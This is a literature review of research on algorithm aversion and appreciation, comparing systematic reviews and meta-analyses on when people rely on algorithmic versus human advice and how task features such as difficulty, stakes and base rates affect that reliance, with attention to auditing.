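*A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) covered 61 peer-reviewed articles published between 1950 and 2018. It sorted the proposed causes of aversion, and the proposed remedies, into five themes. "Expectations and expertise" covers what users know and what they expect of an aid. "Decision autonomy" is about how much control they keep, and "incentivization" is about whether they have a reason to use the aid. "Cognitive compatibility" is about whether the aid suits the way people think, and "divergent rationalities" is about people and algorithms using different standards for a good decision. *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names similar causes more concretely, including a lack of expertise, a feeling that intuition has no place in the decision, less control over the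 outcome and no incentive to adopt AI.

These themes overlap, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a sales forecaster who isn't allowed to adjust a model's figure lacks control over the decision and also cannot use a hunch about the market. If an experiment allows adjustments and the forecaster then accepts the model, the reason could be either the added control or the chance to use the hunch. The review's main conclusion is that research on algorithm aversion needs to integrate its theories.

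Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *What influences algorithmic decision-making*, searched seven academic databases, followed up citations and ended with 80 empirical studies. From these studies they derived four categories of factors: the algorithm, the individual, the task, and "high-level" factors, which lie outside the single decision, in the organisation or society around it. Their main finding is that researchers have often studied the algorithm and the individual but have paid very little attention to the task and the high-level factors. This gap matters for auditing because professional standards, firm policy and legal liability would all count as high-level.

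Eckhardt and colleagues asked a broader question. They searched four databases for articles published up to the end of 2023 that combined AI with reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. Of 1,337 results, 45 qualified, and they found another 26 among the articles that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 71. The earliest dates from 2018, and 31 appeared in 2023, so this survey can share hardly any studies with the one by Burton and colleagues. They sort the literature by environment, interaction, user and system, with nine subcategories. They conclude that most studies examine one factor at a time, usually a feature of the system, and neglect how factors combine.

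Several of the nine subcategories describe study methods rather than causes of reliance in the ordinary sense. They record how researchers measured reliance, where they found participants and whether the AI was real. This helps anyone comparing experiments, but it means the survey covers methods as much as factors. Its evidence for a given factor often comes from one or two experiments. On task difficulty, for example, it cites Bogert and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied more on an algorithm when the task was harder.

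The table below shows approximate matches between the three classifications. A dash means that a review has no obviously corresponding category. For the five themes of Burton and colleagues, the effect is the proposed cause of aversion, not a measured average.

| Factor | Burton and colleagues | Mahmud and colleagues | Eckhardt and colleagues | Reported or proposed effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
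| User's knowledge and expectations | Expectations and expertise | Individual | User | Wrong expectations and lack of expertise lead to rejection; explanations may help only experts | Adoption and reliance combined; appropriate reliance |
| Control over the decision | Decision autonomy | – | – | Less control, more rejection | Adoption and reliance combined |
| Incentives | Incentivization | – | – | No incentive, more rejection | Adoption and reliance combined |
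| Fit with the user's thinking | Cognitive compatibility | – | – | Poor fit, more rejection | Adoption and reliance combined |
| Standards of a good decision | Divergent rationalities | – | – | Conflicting standards, more rejection | Adoption and reliance combined |
| Task difficulty | – | Task | Environment | Harder task, more reliance | Reliance |
| Time pressure | – | – | Environment | Some influence, no settled direction | Reliance |
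| Deciding before seeing the advice | – | – | Interaction | May protect against bad advice or entrench the first answer | Reliance |
| Training and feedback | – | – | User | Seldom compared | Reliance |
| Explanations and accuracy information | – | Algorithm | System | Mixed | Reliance; appropriate reliance |
| Organisation and society | – | High-level | Environment | Little studied | No settled outcome |

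Only the user's knowledge and expectations clearly appear in all three reviews, and even there the agreement is partly just in the wording. Lack of expertise is listed among the causes of aversion, yet Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more, especially as the task becomes more complex. Both can be true if unfamiliarity with algorithms makes people reject them, while unfamiliarity with the task makes people rely on them.

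The last column matters because evidence that control makes people accept an aid is evidence about adoption or reliance. It doesn't show whether control helps them use the aid well, since someone who can adjust the advice can also make it worse.

### Looking for aversion and finding it

Burton and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as the reluctance of forecasters to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". Mahmud and colleagues likewise start from people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that often outperform them. Both therefore treat under-reliance as the mistake to study. An experiment in which people follow wrong advice doesn't fit this description, and a search for work on aversion is unlikely to return it. The number of studies in these reviews is therefore weak evidence of how common aversion is. The description is also broader than aversion in the strict sense, since it includes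 people who ignore a superior model for reasons unrelated to the advice coming from an algorithm.

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) looked more directly at the contrast between human and algorithm in *Why are we averse towards Algorithms*, which synthesised 84 experiments from 29 publications. They call the findings inconclusive because some papers report algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion.

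Research on appropriate reliance, by contrast, measures over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and only 8 a measure of under-reliance, and the two reviewers say the field somewhat overlooks under-reliance. Other reviews, such as Conti and Romeo's (2025) review of 35 studies, cover only automation bias. Whether people seem to use algorithms too little or too much depends on which reviews one reads. Neither the aversion reviews nor the automation bias reviews can show which problem is more common, because each group selects studies of only one problem.

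The search by Eckhardt and colleagues is more neutral, since it included both kinds of error, but it still depended on vocabulary. They deliberately left out terms such as "trusting behavior", so the database search could miss an experiment that measured the same behaviour under that name. They found some articles that didn't mention reliance in their titles, abstracts or keywords by following citations, though probably not all.

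### Opinions counted as behaviour

Jussupow and colleagues count three things as signs of aversion: choosing a human over an algorithm, using human support more often, and judging a human's actions more favourably. Choosing an adviser is close to adoption and using its support is reliance, but a favourable judgment is an attitude. A factor that lowers people's opinion of algorithms can therefore be listed as a cause of aversion even if nobody has shown that it changes their decisions.

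The survey by Eckhardt and colleagues has the same problem, although they set out to study behaviour. Ten of their 71 articles measured reliance with questionnaire items, such as whether participants agreed that they had relied on the AI, and most of the ten used no other measure. One measured people's intention to accept investment recommendations. Eckhardt and colleagues regard such self-reports as a supplement to behavioural measures.

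Twenty-nine articles used the agreement rate, the most common measure. Only two used the measure of appropriateness that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Most of the evidence behind this survey's list is therefore about how much people rely on an aid rather than how well they rely on it.

### Counting studies is not measuring effects

When a review doesn't report effect sizes, readers may count how many studies found an effect and how many didn't, which can mislead them. Suppose a training course helps people reject wrong advice, but each of ten experiments is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the improvement. On average, four will report that the course works and six will report no effect. A simple count would suggest that the course probably fails, even though it works. Pooling the ten experiments could reveal the improvement and estimate its size.

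Counting articles can also make a factor look stronger than it is. Eckhardt and colleagues report that most of the articles they read indicate that explanations and similar features help to influence reliance. But they also cite a meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) that found the effect of explanations on joint decision-making inconclusive. Both findings can hold because explanations can change how much people rely on an aid without improving their decisions.

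The amount of research on a factor also doesn't show how important it is. In 46 of the 71 articles, researchers showed users an explanation, information about the AI's accuracy or certainty, or both. None of the 71 examined how age or gender relates to reliance, only one looked at group decisions, and the only task characteristic explicitly studied was difficulty. Eckhardt and colleagues call this imbalance "explainability fixation". A likely reason for it is that researchers can change what appears on a screen more easily than they can change an organisation. A list compiled from such studies will therefore include many factors related to screens and few related to organisations, regardless of how much each influences reliance.

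Listing factors separately also hides their interactions. In another study from the survey, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that whether a visual display of uncertainty supports appropriate reliance depends on the complexity of the task. A list that gave uncertainty information a single direction of effect would be wrong for at least some tasks.

### Whose reliance did the studies measure?

Of the 71 articles in the Eckhardt survey, 47 used crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks through online marketplaces). Ten used whoever was conveniently available, nine used experts in the field, mainly in medical studies, and five used students. Auditing isn't one of the survey's thirteen categories of use, and the work on finance and business tends to involve loan applications and stock trading, often with lay people playing the lender. Separate reviews cover the use of AI in auditing.

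This matters only if experts respond differently, and some evidence suggests they do. In a chess experiment by Bayer and colleagues (2022), explanations helped experts rely on the aid appropriately but made no difference to non-experts. If the researchers had tested only novices, they would have concluded that the explanations were useless.

The reviews don't provide enough evidence to say in which direction crowdworker samples mislead. Eckhardt and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a field may reduce cognitive biases and make people rely more on themselves. That would mean less over-reliance among professionals, though possibly more under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis, however, list domain knowledge among the factors that worsened appropriate reliance, based on one study.

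The experiments also differ from professional work in other ways. In 29 of the 71 articles, there was no working AI and the researchers wrote the advice. Some made the advice always right, so over-reliance could not occur. Wrong decisions usually harmed nobody. For example, when participants chose who should receive a donated kidney, no real patient was affected. Sessions were short, and Eckhardt and colleagues point out that an average over a short session can hide opposite trends. One user may be moving toward accepting all the advice and another toward abandoning the aid, while both have the same reliance rate on the day of the study.

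In 54 of the 71 articles, participants received no feedback on their performance during the main task, or the article reported none. This common weakness matches auditors' working conditions, because auditors often never learn whether they were right. Eckhardt and colleagues regard feedback as closer to real work, which is true for a doctor who sees whether patients recover.

Experiments with crowdworkers are still useful because random assignment shows whether a change in the display or procedure altered behaviour in the people tested. If it did, that is a good reason to try the same change with professionals. But these experiments can't show how often professionals over-rely or under-rely.

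### Do newer reviews change the picture?

Later reviewers have moved away from treating aversion as the thing to explain. Baines, Dalal and colleagues, in *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), kept 120 of 755 articles and sorted the factors by adviser, decision-maker and environment, much as the earlier reviews had. But they did not divide people's reactions into aversion and appreciation, and they separated asking for advice from using it. On adoption, they found that people seek advice more from an adviser they consider competent, whether human or AI. People tend to consider humans more competent at reading emotions and AI more competent at technical or mathematical work.

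Research in medicine partly addresses the worry about crowdworkers. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) selected 45 relevant studies from 5,850 articles on tools that help clinicians make decisions. The tools sometimes improved decisions and sometimes did not, and the reason was not always clear. Inconsistent results are therefore not limited to experiments on hotel reviews and house prices, and recruiting professionals may not be enough to remove them.

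Other recent reviews repeat older complaints, drawing on more material. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026) criticises the field for neglecting realistic decisions, and adds that users' engagement with advice is valuable but has a downside. Samu (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool*, describes a "fluency trap" that often raises trust without improving decisions. The largest of these reviews, *In the Shadow of Judgment*, covers 1,493 articles from 2016 to 2024, about twenty times as many as Eckhardt and colleagues covered, but still finds a fragmented literature whose unclear concepts hinder synthesis.

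The clearest change is in the outcome researchers measure. Raees and Papangelis, who ran their last search in December 2025, found the measures of Schemmer and colleagues in ten of their 22 studies, compared with two of the 71 in the Eckhardt survey. The newer review also weakens the case for the features that earlier researchers studied most. Explanations based on examples or on the inputs that mattered had no effect on appropriate reliance, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty, but each of these findings rests on one to three studies.

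## Do people prefer human advice to algorithmic advice?

Experiments have found both preferences. Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine being patients and found that they followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. In Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), people given logic problems agreed with an argument more if they thought an "expert system" had produced it than if they thought a person had. Aversion to algorithmic advice is still the better known finding. Reports of it go back at least to Meehl (1954), who described experts' scepticism on being told that statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that stories like this circulated for decades before anyone tested them.

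Part of the conflict arises because later papers have cited Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), an influential paper on algorithm aversion, as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The paper is about what people do after they have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Before seeing any mistakes, its participants either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

### The same advice under two labels

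To isolate the effect of the source, Logg and colleagues kept the advice constant and changed only its description. The experiments followed the judge-advisor format, and the advice was always an average of earlier participants' guesses. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his true weight.

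| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a person's weight, university sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In every task, people moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This held even when they were predicting how much a man or woman would like a potential date. A group of 119 academics, many recruited through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment, tried to predict the result of the dating task. On average, they expected the weight of advice to be 0.14 higher when the advice was labelled as coming from humans, but it was about 0.12 lower.

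The word "algorithm" may make advice more persuasive because it suggests that the advice is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 346 effects, found that cues about the adviser's quality were the only unique predictor of how far people moved toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 16-point difference between low and high quality is about as large as the difference between the two labels in the table.

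The human advisers in these experiments were also ordinary people, either 48 strangers or one other participant. Someone who prefers an algorithm to 48 strangers may still prefer a doctor to an algorithm, so these results don't contradict those of Promberger and Baron.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 403 people had to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making any estimate, they chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

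Participants' confidence ratings help explain the difference. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), but people rated their own future estimate higher (2.86) than a fellow participant's (2.53). When an experiment lets people choose only between their own judgment and an algorithm's, overconfidence in themselves can therefore look like aversion to the algorithm.

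Professional experience had a stronger effect. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 online workers and to 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them for the government. Three of the tasks were forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers again gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals did worse than the online workers when it was labelled as algorithmic, because they made so little use of it.

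The experts under-relied on the algorithm, but this is hardly algorithm aversion, since they ignored advice from people too. The sample is also small, and the groups differed in gender as well as expertise, with men making up 67 of the 70 professionals but only about half of the online workers. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts.

### Capability and personalisation

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that tries to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. It combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It expresses each effect as Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, in standard deviations. Positive values favour AI.

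Qin and colleagues propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. Their "Capability–Personalization Framework" predicts that people will appreciate AI only when they see it as more capable and personalisation as unnecessary. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the research with comments from one of the researchers, reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis because they want someone to recognise their individual circumstances.

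To test this, the researchers sorted the studies into 93 decision contexts and had coders rate each context on the two dimensions. People preferred AI where it was rated more capable and personalisation unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other contexts they preferred humans (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 58% of the time in the first group of contexts. In the second group, the response to the human would be more favourable about 64% of the time.

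The supplement to the meta-analysis separates the four possible combinations. These figures leave out eight outliers:

| | Personalisation unnecessary | Personalisation necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

So a capable system isn't enough for people to prefer it if the task seems personal. But the need for personalisation appears to matter only when AI is capable. When AI seems worse than a human, people prefer the human whether or not the task is personal. The four signs stayed the same when the researchers changed the cut-off between high and low ratings and when they dropped the weaker studies. They also classified tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but no combination involving those ratings predicted appreciation.

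The framework is about what people perceive, but the ratings came from coders rather than from participants in the original studies, according to an article from MIT Sloan. The coders' sense of where AI is capable may partly reflect where they would welcome it themselves, which would make the framework look more successful than it is. The two dimensions also leave a lot unexplained. Even in the one favourable combination, the 80% prediction interval, where the researchers would expect most new studies to fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies of capable, impersonal AI should still find mild aversion.

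Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, for attitudes than for behaviour, and in countries with low unemployment. It was stronger, too, when each participant responded to only one source instead of comparing both. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which does not fit well with the idea that people resist AI because they are unfamiliar with it.

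### How much of the resistance comes from study design?

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, argue that consumers' resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Their meta-analysis covers 440 effects from 76,142 people, in work published between 2002 and 2023. On average, they find real but small resistance to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time.

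Aversion to algorithmic advice has also declined, from an average of −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. For judgments of performance or competence, the recent average is 0.02, which indicates no aversion. Feelings about AI (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) remained slightly negative. People seem to have accepted that AI is competent somewhat faster than they have come to like or choose it. However, the data end in 2023, so they include little experience with the language models people now use every day.

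The results for individual design features give the claim about artefacts mixed support:

| Design feature | More resistance | Less resistance | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human used for comparison | Expert: −0.27 | Non-expert: 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Autonomy of the AI | Extensive: −0.28 | Limited: −0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Sources each participant responds to | Both: −0.38 | One: −0.19 | 0.040 |
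| Outcome measured | Other: −0.23 | Behaviour: −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Real incentives | No: −0.22 | Yes: −0.16 | 0.54 |
| Setting | Field: −0.25 | Not field: −0.21 | 0.80 |

The first three features make a clear difference. The evidence is weaker for the last three, which concern realism. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance shrinks overall as studies become more realistic, but none of these three differences is statistically significant on its own. Field studies, which supplied only 21 of the 440 effects, found slightly more resistance than the rest. Logg and Schlund (2024) also attribute the conflict between findings of aversion and appreciation to the difference between hypothetical and real judgments. The results for incentives and behaviour fit this explanation but don't establish it.

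People who consider both human and algorithmic advice don't always prefer the human advice. When Logg and colleagues let 52 students choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

### Different comparisons under one name

*An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) explains that results vary so much with study design because researchers share neither definitions of "aversion" and "appreciation" nor a way to measure them. The paper defines aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making, which is broader than giving less weight to an algorithm's advice. It distinguishes four kinds of decision, according to whether a person is evaluating an algorithm, a human adviser, their own judgment or some combination of these.

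Whether a study finds that people prefer human advice can depend on which human it compares with the algorithm, so the finding should specify the human. In the airline experiment, preference for the algorithm fell from 88% to 66% when the alternative was the participant's own judgment instead of a stranger's. Across the studies that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, the average aversion to algorithms disappeared when the human was a non-expert instead of an expert.

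The algorithm's role matters as much. A judge can ignore an aid that recommends a sentence, but not a system that passes sentence. People who object to such a system may be objecting to the loss of human control rather than to the quality of its output. An earlier review by Jussupow and colleagues, *Why are we averse towards Algorithms*, identified the algorithm's agency and the degree of human involvement as influences on aversion. The table's row on autonomy is consistent with this, since resistance was close to zero when the AI had limited autonomy. Many experiments on aversion are therefore poor evidence about decision aids, which leave the decision to a person.

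Researchers also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Jussupow and colleagues distinguish a computational procedure from the physical or digital object that contains it. The two large meta-analyses include both, and their findings on robots seem to conflict. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was more pronounced for robots, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots (d = −0.83). The latter estimate is based on 13 effects, and the robots in the two analyses may have been doing different jobs. Reactions to a restaurant robot are also of little relevance to someone deciding whether to use a fraud model.

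### Judging advice and acting on it

A third meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, by Jin, Yang and colleagues, divides studies by the participant's role. Bystanders evaluate content from a person or an AI without having to use it, while decision-makers have to accept or reject a recommendation. Bystanders showed no significant preference for either source. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. In an example from the American Marketing Association's summary, people rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's when they don't have to act on it, but are more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommends.

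If that is right, surveys in which people rate AI advice will underestimate how often they reject it. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation is stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, which fits this account. The figures from Zehnle and colleagues do not fit it, because resistance was, if anything, slightly weaker when researchers measured behaviour.

The distinction between bystanders and decision-makers cannot by itself resolve the conflict, because participants in the weight-of-advice experiments were decision-makers, mostly with a small prize at stake for accuracy, and they also favoured the algorithm. Psychological distance could reconcile the findings, since people have little personal interest in the weight of a stranger in a photograph. So could the source of the human advice, since people have less reason to favour a fellow participant over an algorithm than to favour a health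 adviser. These studies have not tested the two explanations against each other. Even among decision-makers, stated preferences may be a poor guide to behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that a stated preference for human advice did not predict how much people used it.

### Is there a general default?

Averaged across all the research, people slightly favour humans. In the newest large meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 468 effects, customers also responded less favourably on average to AI agents such as chatbots and recommendation algorithms.

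But these averages depend on which situations researchers chose to study. Of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues collected, 355 compare AI with a human expert, and 351 involve AI with extensive autonomy. Both features increase resistance, so a collection with more advisory tools and fewer experts would probably have an average closer to zero. The effects also vary widely, with a 95% prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new study could plausibly find strong aversion or strong appreciation.

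The average is therefore a poor predictor of how people will respond to a particular aid. It is safer to consider what they will compare the aid with. If the aid offers a numerical estimate and the alternative is another layperson's guess, the evidence suggests that people will tend to prefer the aid's advice. If the alternative is a human specialist, such as the valuation expert an auditor might consult, some preference for the human is more likely. If the alternative is the user's own professional judgment, the user may give little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm.

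### Preferring a source and using it well

A clear preference for one kind of advice doesn't show that people rely on it appropriately. Logg and colleagues demonstrated this in a further experiment with 671 people, who were told how each piece of advice was produced. One group received the guess of one person chosen at random from 314, and the other received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314.

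If your guess is about as good as one other person's, a reasonable benchmark is to average the two, which means a weight of advice of 0.5. If the advice already averages 314 such guesses, yours is only one of 315, so the benchmark is 314/315, or practically 1. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight, but they fell 0.66 short of the benchmark for the algorithm and only 0.26 short for the person.

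Giving more weight to algorithmic advice can also make a forecast worse. Logg and colleagues asked national security professionals and online workers to forecast whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, and the event happened on 29 December. Someone who first said 40% would have moved to 33% by giving the advice a weight of 0.25, and to 26%, a less accurate forecast, by giving it a weight of 0.5. In the photograph task, where the advice was off by one pound, giving it more weight improved estimates.

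## How does the kind of task change reliance?

Someone who lets a program choose a route across town may refuse to let one choose a partner. Researchers have mostly tried to explain such differences by varying one feature of the task at a time: how objective the task seems, whether people think their own case is special, how hard the task is, and how serious an error would be. Fewer have looked at time pressure or at how common each possible answer is.

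### Tasks that seem objective

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, call a task objective if it involves facts that can be measured and counted, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and based more on opinion or intuition. They argue that the kind of task affects reliance because people think machines are capable of logic but not of feeling or intuition, and so expect algorithms to do badly at tasks they would do by feel themselves.

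In one experiment, Facebook ads offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the rates were about the same, at 1.8% and 1.6%. Clicks show interest in an adviser, which is closer to adoption than to reliance, and dating differs from finance in more than objectivity.

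A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the task constant. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. Among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36). This is consistent with beliefs about machines' abilities causing the effect.

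A task's objectivity can't fully explain reliance, though, because Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even in predictions of romantic attraction, a highly subjective topic. But those participants were making predictions about strangers. Someone choosing their own partner has more reason to want an adviser who understands them.

### The belief that one's own case is special

Patients hesitate to leave medical diagnosis to a machine, even though it involves plenty of measurable facts. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will take less account than a human of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers presented the care as personalised, when the patient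 was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues also links the need for personalisation to resistance to AI.

The last of these results would be good news for decision aids, which only support a human, if it held up, but later experiments have had mixed results. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, in some experiments people accept a doctor who uses AI as readily as one who does not, while in others they see the doctor as less competent, empathetic or trustworthy once they know about the AI.

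Researchers have also disputed how strong the resistance is. In three of the original studies, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 4 meant indifference, and higher scores favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, point out that whenever the computer had the better record, participants on average preferred it to the human, with average scores from 4.64 to 5.97.

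Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, reply that they never claimed people always reject AI. They claimed that a better record persuaded people less when it was a computer's than when it was a human's. They also cite a study in which people chose among human and computer providers that differed in accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did, and price mattered far less than either. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a larger gap would presumably have mattered more. Both sides can be right, because people will give up some accuracy to have a human provider, but only a limited amount.

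An American experiment, *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, fits this reading. Overall, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor over an AI clinic. Telling them that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, and promising that the AI clinic would listen carefully multiplied them by 1.27. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing the AI, these changes would raise that chance to about 60% and 56% respectively.

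### Harder tasks

Difficulty ought to increase reliance, at least when the aid isn't also less accurate on the harder cases. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could consult an aid that they knew was right 70% of the time. They would do better to follow its advice whenever their own chance of being right was below 70%, which would be on the harder displays.

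Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether people behave this way in three experiments with 1,500 participants in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, first alone and then with advice. The advice was described as coming either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number under both descriptions.

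In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.13 higher for difficult photographs than for easy ones when the advice seemed to come from the crowd, and about 0.17 higher when it seemed to come from the algorithm. Difficulty therefore mainly made people more willing to take advice from either source. It also increased their preference for the algorithm by a small but consistent amount, between 0.035 and 0.04 in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where every participant saw both labels, people reliably preferred the algorithm only on difficult photographs.

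In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice 0.11 less weight when it came from the crowd and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. They still relied on the algorithm more when the photograph was hard. But Bogert and colleagues cite one earlier paper that found no effect of difficulty on algorithm appreciation and another that found people relied less on algorithms as the task became harder.

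### Serious consequences

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues found that people were less likely to pick the adviser with the better record when more was at stake. They had predicted the opposite, expecting people to choose more carefully when the stakes were higher.

In one experiment, 143 German students imagined running a business and decided whether an algorithm or human experts should carry out a service. Each student saw one of six services. Three could have grave consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), and three mostly could not (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%, and they earned €4 if the service succeeded. Choosing the humans therefore cost them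 40 cents on average, whatever the service. For the serious services, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for the less serious ones. The students also rated how serious the services were on a ten-point scale, and each extra point lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about four percentage points.

The differences in seriousness were imaginary, since nobody's scan was at risk and the real payment never changed. The services also differed in how automated they are in practice. Weather forecasting, for example, is less serious than driving but also more automated. The students chose the algorithm more often for services that are already widely automated, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Some students may not have believed that a driverless car would do better than a driver. Castelo and colleagues also report less reliance on algorithms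 when the stakes are high, but Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which the size of the consequences made no difference.

Reliance may also depend on which error people fear. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports that people are less willing to follow an AI than a human when told they need no medical care, and that this reluctance is weaker when they are told they may need urgent care. One explanation is that a false all-clear can be fatal, whereas a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

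Many professional tasks are both difficult and serious. An auditor checking a bank's estimate of its future loan losses has reason to want an algorithm's help and reason to be wary of it. No experiment described here varied difficulty and stakes together, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. But the two effects don't necessarily cancel out, because the researchers measured different behaviour. Filiz and colleagues asked participants to choose who should do the job, which is close to adoption, while Bogert and colleagues measured how far people changed their answers after getting advice. A firm could be slow to buy a tool for its most serious judgments, and the staff who eventually get it could rely on it most in the cases they are least able to check.

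### Time pressure

Time pressure could plausibly raise or lower reliance. Accepting a recommendation is faster than checking it, so a person in a hurry has a reason to accept. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research that treats over-reliance as this kind of rational trade-off. But advice also takes time to read, and someone who already has an answer can save that time by ignoring it. The survey by Eckhardt and colleagues found that time pressure had some influence on reliance, but the direction was unsettled.

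Experiments on difficulty don't show how time pressure affects reliance. Bogert and colleagues' participants chose to spend longer on the harder photographs. To isolate time pressure, an experiment would have to set deadlines for equally hard cases and then check whether any extra agreement was with right or wrong advice. Extra agreement with wrong advice would matter more for auditors, who work to reporting deadlines.

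### Rare and common answers

The base rate of an outcome, which is how often it occurs among all cases, affects how likely a warning is to be correct. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 accounting entries are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent entries and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 8 fraudulent entries and 99 honest ones. The model is right about 899 of the 1,000 entries, yet more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. Someone who knows only that the model is 90% accurate will trust each warning far too much.

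The aid can get base rates wrong as well. Von Felten and colleagues built two versions of their diagnostic tool, one from equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue fever, and one from data that heavily over-represented dengue. The second version suggested dengue far too often. Each of the 46 participants judged 60 cases with each version. The researchers selected the cases so that both versions were right exactly half the time and differed only in their pattern of errors.

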